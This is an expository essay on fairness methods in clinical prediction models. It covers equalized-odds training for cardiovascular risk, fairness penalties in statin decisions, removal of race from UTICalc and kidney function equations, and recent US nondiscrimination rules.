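Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods reach equality by making every group worse off or by lowering performance for the better-served groups. They think researchers rarely measure this loss, let alone justify it. They propose setting a minimum acceptable level of performance for every group and trying to bring the worst-served groups up to it.

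A minimum protects group A because the programme can meet it without lowering A's sensitivity, but it may not protect B. If the minimum were a sensitivity of 80%, the programme would have to adopt the option in the second row of the table, where screening does B more harm than good. A minimum net benefit would avoid this, though the programme would have to agree on how harmful a false alarm is.

Hardt and colleagues defended such losses partly as an incentive to predict better, but in medicine patients would bear the cost in the meantime.

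### Equalized odds in a heart disease model

Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, ran one of the first experiments of this kind on hospital records. They used Stanford data on 250,509 patients aged 40 or over. During follow-up, which averaged about three years, 3,388 of these patients had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease.

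In one study, researchers trained two neural networks against each other. The first predicted a patient's risk of an event. The second predicted the patient's group from that risk score and from whether the patient had the event. Training penalized the first network whenever the second predicted the group well. If the second network can do no better than chance, then patients who had an event have the same distribution of scores in every group, and the same is true of patients who did not, so the model satisfies equalized odds at every threshold.

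Across four age groups, the method reduced the variation in miss rates by 88% at a threshold of 7.5%, and the variation in false positive rates by 44%. But the resulting model ranked patients less well. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had an event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not.

| Age | Had an event | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, trained for equalized odds |
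| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40–55 | 0.6% | 0.726 | 0.689 |
| 55–65 | 1.3% | 0.741 | 0.742 |
| 65–75 | 2.0% | 0.699 | 0.672 |
| 75 and over | 4.0% | 0.679 | 0.662 |
| Everyone | 1.4% | 0.773 | 0.694 |

Ranking got worse in three of the four age groups and stayed about the same in the fourth. The overall drop, from 0.773 to 0.694, was about twice the drop in any one group, probably because age itself is such a good predictor. People over 75 had more than six times as many events as people under 55, but equalized odds requires healthy 80-year-olds to have the same scores as healthy 50-year-olds. The model therefore couldn't use much of the predictive information in age.

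When the team equalized across racial groups instead, the overall AUC fell to 0.742. The AUC rose slightly for Hispanic patients (from 0.721 to 0.724) and fell for Black patients (from 0.785 to 0.740). The figures for small groups are uncertain because the test set was a tenth of the data and would have contained only about 24 Black patients with an event.

Pfohl and colleagues reported no loss of calibration, based on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. In the age experiment, the score improved from 0.0143 to 0.0136. This is not very reassuring, because a model that gave everyone the average risk of 1.35% would score about 0.0133, which is better than either.

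They also cautioned that if the data are too poor to predict well for one group, their method, equalized odds, holds every other group down to that level. Training might in principle offset this by improving predictions for the worst-served group, but any such gain was smaller than the loss for most groups.

### Penalties and net benefit in statin decisions

AUC does not show whether patients are better off, so the next step was to measure net benefit. In their 2022 study of statins, Pfohl and colleagues used American insurance claims from 2007 to 2019 to predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years. They included people aged 40 to 75 with no history of heart disease or statin use, and compared six ways to train a model:

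- ordinary training on everyone together
- a separate model for each group
- two penalties for unequal performance between groups
- two methods that keep giving more weight to whichever group the model serves worst

Ordinary training on all groups together usually gave the highest AUC in every group. None of the alternatives consistently produced more net benefit at a threshold of 7.5% or 20%, though separate models for each group and one of the worst-group methods did slightly better in a few cases. Once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for poor calibration, no method beat ordinary training in any group. The few gains had come from better calibration, which a developer can achieve without a fairness penalty.

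Another experiment added a training penalty for departing from equalized odds, with weights from very light to very heavy. Without the penalty, Black patients had the highest sensitivity and false positive rate and Asian patients had the lowest, in line with how common heart attacks and strokes were in each group. The penalty removed most of these differences, but AUC fell in all five racial and ethnic groups as the penalty grew heavier.

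Heavy penalties also moved everyone's score towards the average risk, so the model overestimated risk for people unlikely to have a heart attack or stroke and underestimated it for people likely to have one. Net benefit fell in every group, including the groups whose sensitivity had been lowest.

Most of that loss in benefit came from distorted scores rather than worse ranking, so adjusting the thresholds recovered much of it. But the adjustment also brought back the gaps in error rates, which were about as large as under ordinary training or larger.

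The study assumes that the records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group. If doctors missed more of them in one group, the model with the highest measured net benefit might be the best at predicting diagnoses rather than actual heart attacks and strokes. This is a serious limitation, but it doesn't support using equalized odds instead, because a developer would have to check equalized odds against the same records.

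The study also assumes that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold. This is reasonable for statins, which are cheap, but less so for transplants or for a clinic with a few dozen places. When treatment is scarce, some people who would benefit go without it, and a calibrated model may leave more of them in one group than in another. A hospital then has a reason to consider giving priority to the worst-off and stating this openly in its rules, as Coots and colleagues recommend for kidneys.

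### A urinary infection calculator without race

Developers removed race from UTICalc, a calculator doctors were already using to help decide whether a feverish child aged 2 to 23 months needs a urine test. Children that young can't give a sample on request, so getting one quickly means passing a catheter into the bladder, which is uncomfortable. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have a urinary infection.

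The 2018 version estimated a child's risk from five yes-or-no facts:

- under 12 months old
- a girl or an uncircumcised boy
- Black
- a fever above 39°C
- no other apparent source of the fever

The first model recommended a catheter at a risk of 2% or more. A second model then added the results of the urine test and recommended antibiotics at a risk of 5% or more.

In 2020 the developers examined what would happen if they removed race from the model. Sensitivity became more equal, but the number of infections diagnosed hardly changed. They kept race in the model and added an alert for children who reached the threshold only because of their race. In 2022 they removed race and added two inputs: whether the child had had a urinary infection before, and whether the fever had lasted at least 48 hours.

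Anderson and colleagues compared the 2018 and 2022 versions on 292 children, of whom 112 were Black. They measured both sensitivity and expected utility, an average of how good the outcomes are, from 0 to 1. To calculate expected utility, they drew a tree of the possible events for a child: a catheter or none, a positive or negative urine test, an infection or none, and antibiotics that work or fail. They gave each final outcome a value and weighted it by its probability.

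| | 2018 version, with race | 2022 version, without race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in sensitivity between Black and nonblack children | 44 points | 14 points |
| Children for whom the model recommends a catheter | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| Expected utility | 0.9504 | 0.9499 |
| Gap in expected utility between Black and nonblack children | 0.0151 | 0.0068 |

The new version changed the recommendation for about a quarter of the children, although the total number of catheters would have fallen by only seven. Among Black children, 27 recommendations changed from no to yes and 7 from yes to no. Among nonblack children, 8 changed from no to yes and 35 from yes to no.

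Anderson and colleagues conclude that the new version is fairer by equal opportunity but no fairer in its outcomes. The invented groups show that this can happen, but it is less clear whether it happened here.

The values in the tree came from medical bills. A visit without a catheter cost $900, a visit with one cost about $1,324, and a missed infection meant a second visit and a $4 course of antibiotics. These figures leave out pain, a parent's worry and kidney damage. The antibiotics were so cheap that giving them without any test always came out best in the calculation, so the researchers removed that option from the tree.

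They then transformed the bills so that a doctor would be indifferent between using a catheter and not using one at a risk of 2%, to match UTICalc's threshold. The transformation squares the distance between each bill and $1,117.50. Because that figure is almost halfway between the bills for a healthy child with a catheter and one without, the two outcomes end up with nearly the same value. Dozens of healthy children could therefore be given or spared a catheter with hardly any effect on the average, so it is not surprising that expected utility barely changed.

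The gap in expected utility is also hard to interpret, because Black children had the higher expected utility under both versions. The calculation uses each version's own risk estimates. The 2018 version tended to give Black children lower risks, so it would predict fewer of the infections that lower utility. If those risks were too low, Black children would have looked better off than they were. The researchers found similar average utilities after recalibrating both versions, but 112 children are too few to be confident about calibration in that group.

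The small sample also affects the main conclusion. The gap in expected utility shrank by more than half, but the researchers treat this as no improvement because the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). A non-significant result does not show that there was no change. Showing that would require an equivalence test of the kind Watson and colleagues recommend.

The reported statistics are also difficult to reconcile. The gap in sensitivity fell by about two standard deviations, with a reported p-value below 0.0001. The gap in expected utility fell by about three standard deviations, which would normally be stronger evidence of a change, yet its reported p-value is 0.44. The contrast between a real reduction in the sensitivity gap and no real reduction in the utility gap depends on these two p-values.

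The 2022 version removed race and also added the history of infections and the length of the fever. These additions may account for some of the change in sensitivity, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of removing race. The 2020 analysis is better evidence for the effect of removing race, and it suggests that this change alone narrows the gap.

How much the 27 Black children gained from the new version depends on how many of them had an infection. A catheter could have led to treatment days earlier for those who did, but it was an unpleasant procedure with no benefit for the rest. The new version also meant that 35 nonblack children avoided the procedure.

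### Removing race from other tools

According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

Kidney disease provides the most evidence. Before 2021, laboratories typically reported two estimates of kidney function from the same blood test, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, as a kidney specialist explains in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The estimate for Black patients was higher, so their disease looked less advanced and some joined the transplant list later than they otherwise would have. A new equation in 2021 left out race, but health systems have adopted it unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026).

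In July 2022, the organization that runs the American transplant list banned the race-based estimates, and in January 2023 it told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old estimates had delayed, according to Durham (2025). By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to an epocrates summary of a study by Khazanchi and colleagues.

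ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports that transplants for other racial groups did not fall, even though giving a kidney to one patient usually means another goes without. It also quotes a specialist who says that getting onto the waitlist remains the harder problem. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* adds that transplant centres have applied the policy inconsistently and that researchers do not yet know its long-term results.

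These extra transplants followed from a policy that gave patients back the time they had lost, which Khazanchi, in a statement quoted by Lapid for Reuters, called a "reparative" approach. A new formula alone would have helped future patients but would not have moved up those already on the list. The extra transplants therefore do not isolate the effect of removing race from a formula.

There is weaker evidence from twelve health systems around Philadelphia that dropped race from four tools, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. After they changed the kidney equation, 721 patients joined the transplant list or moved up it, and 63 of them had a transplant in 2023, though some might have had one anyway. The other three tools concern lung function, vaginal birth after a caesarean, and anaemia in pregnancy, according to DELCO.Today's *Regional Coalition of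 Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024).

Removing race from the kidney formula gave Black patients higher priority because the old formula had made them look healthier. In other tools, race has the opposite effect. An American heart disease calculator estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors, and KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warns that this could lead doctors to overprescribe statins to them. Without race, fewer Black patients would qualify for statins, which is an improvement only if the higher estimates were wrong.

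Removing race from a risk model can give a group more care or less. To judge the change, a hospital needs to know whether the estimates are accurate without race and what doctors do with them.

### What American law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule extends this ban to the use of "patient care decision support tools" (wording from AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*).

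Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), hospitals and other health organizations have a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In a letter about AI, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained that the rule does not prescribe particular steps.

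These duties do not require equal sensitivity or any other metric. They depend on a tool's inputs, not its results, so a hospital could comply and still overlook a fault like the one in the program that predicted costs instead of illness. Removing race from UTICalc does not exempt it from the rule, because it still uses age and sex.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which do not include the section on decision tools, and says that the rest of the rule remains in force.

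In July 2026, HHS also ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The new regulations took effect immediately, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that there was no public comment period. The head of HHS's civil rights office said it would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic," but HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

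This changed the regulations for Title VI, a separate law from Section 1557. But officials who now look for intent under Title VI may also read Section 1557 more narrowly. A gap in sensitivity between racial groups is probably weaker grounds for a federal case than it was a year ago, and a hospital that set separate thresholds by race to close such a gap could face a complaint about the thresholds.

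### When enforcement helps

Enforcing a fairness measure is most likely to help when the gap comes from poor data or a poorly fitted model, because better predictions can then close it. In the 2022 statin study, the ordinary model overestimated risk in every group. A light penalty for unequal error rates improved its calibration, with little or no loss of net benefit. Patients were worse off only when the researchers increased the penalty beyond the point where it improved calibration.

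A developer can use this pattern as a test by training the model several times with increasing weights on the fairness penalty and recording each group's net benefit. If the gap narrows at first and no group loses net benefit, the original model had a fault worth finding. If every reduction in the gap lowers some group's net benefit, the gap probably reflects real differences in risk, or missing information about one group, which no penalty can supply.

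The fairness test depends on the accuracy of the diagnoses in the records. If doctors miss more disease in one group, a measured gap between groups may not be real, and a penalty that removes it can create a real gap.

Once developers know the fault, they can often repair it directly. Choi and colleagues did this with the race and ethnicity terms in PLCOm2012, and Lotter did it by using separate thresholds for different X-ray views. Neither repair required worse predictions for one group to make its error rates match another's.
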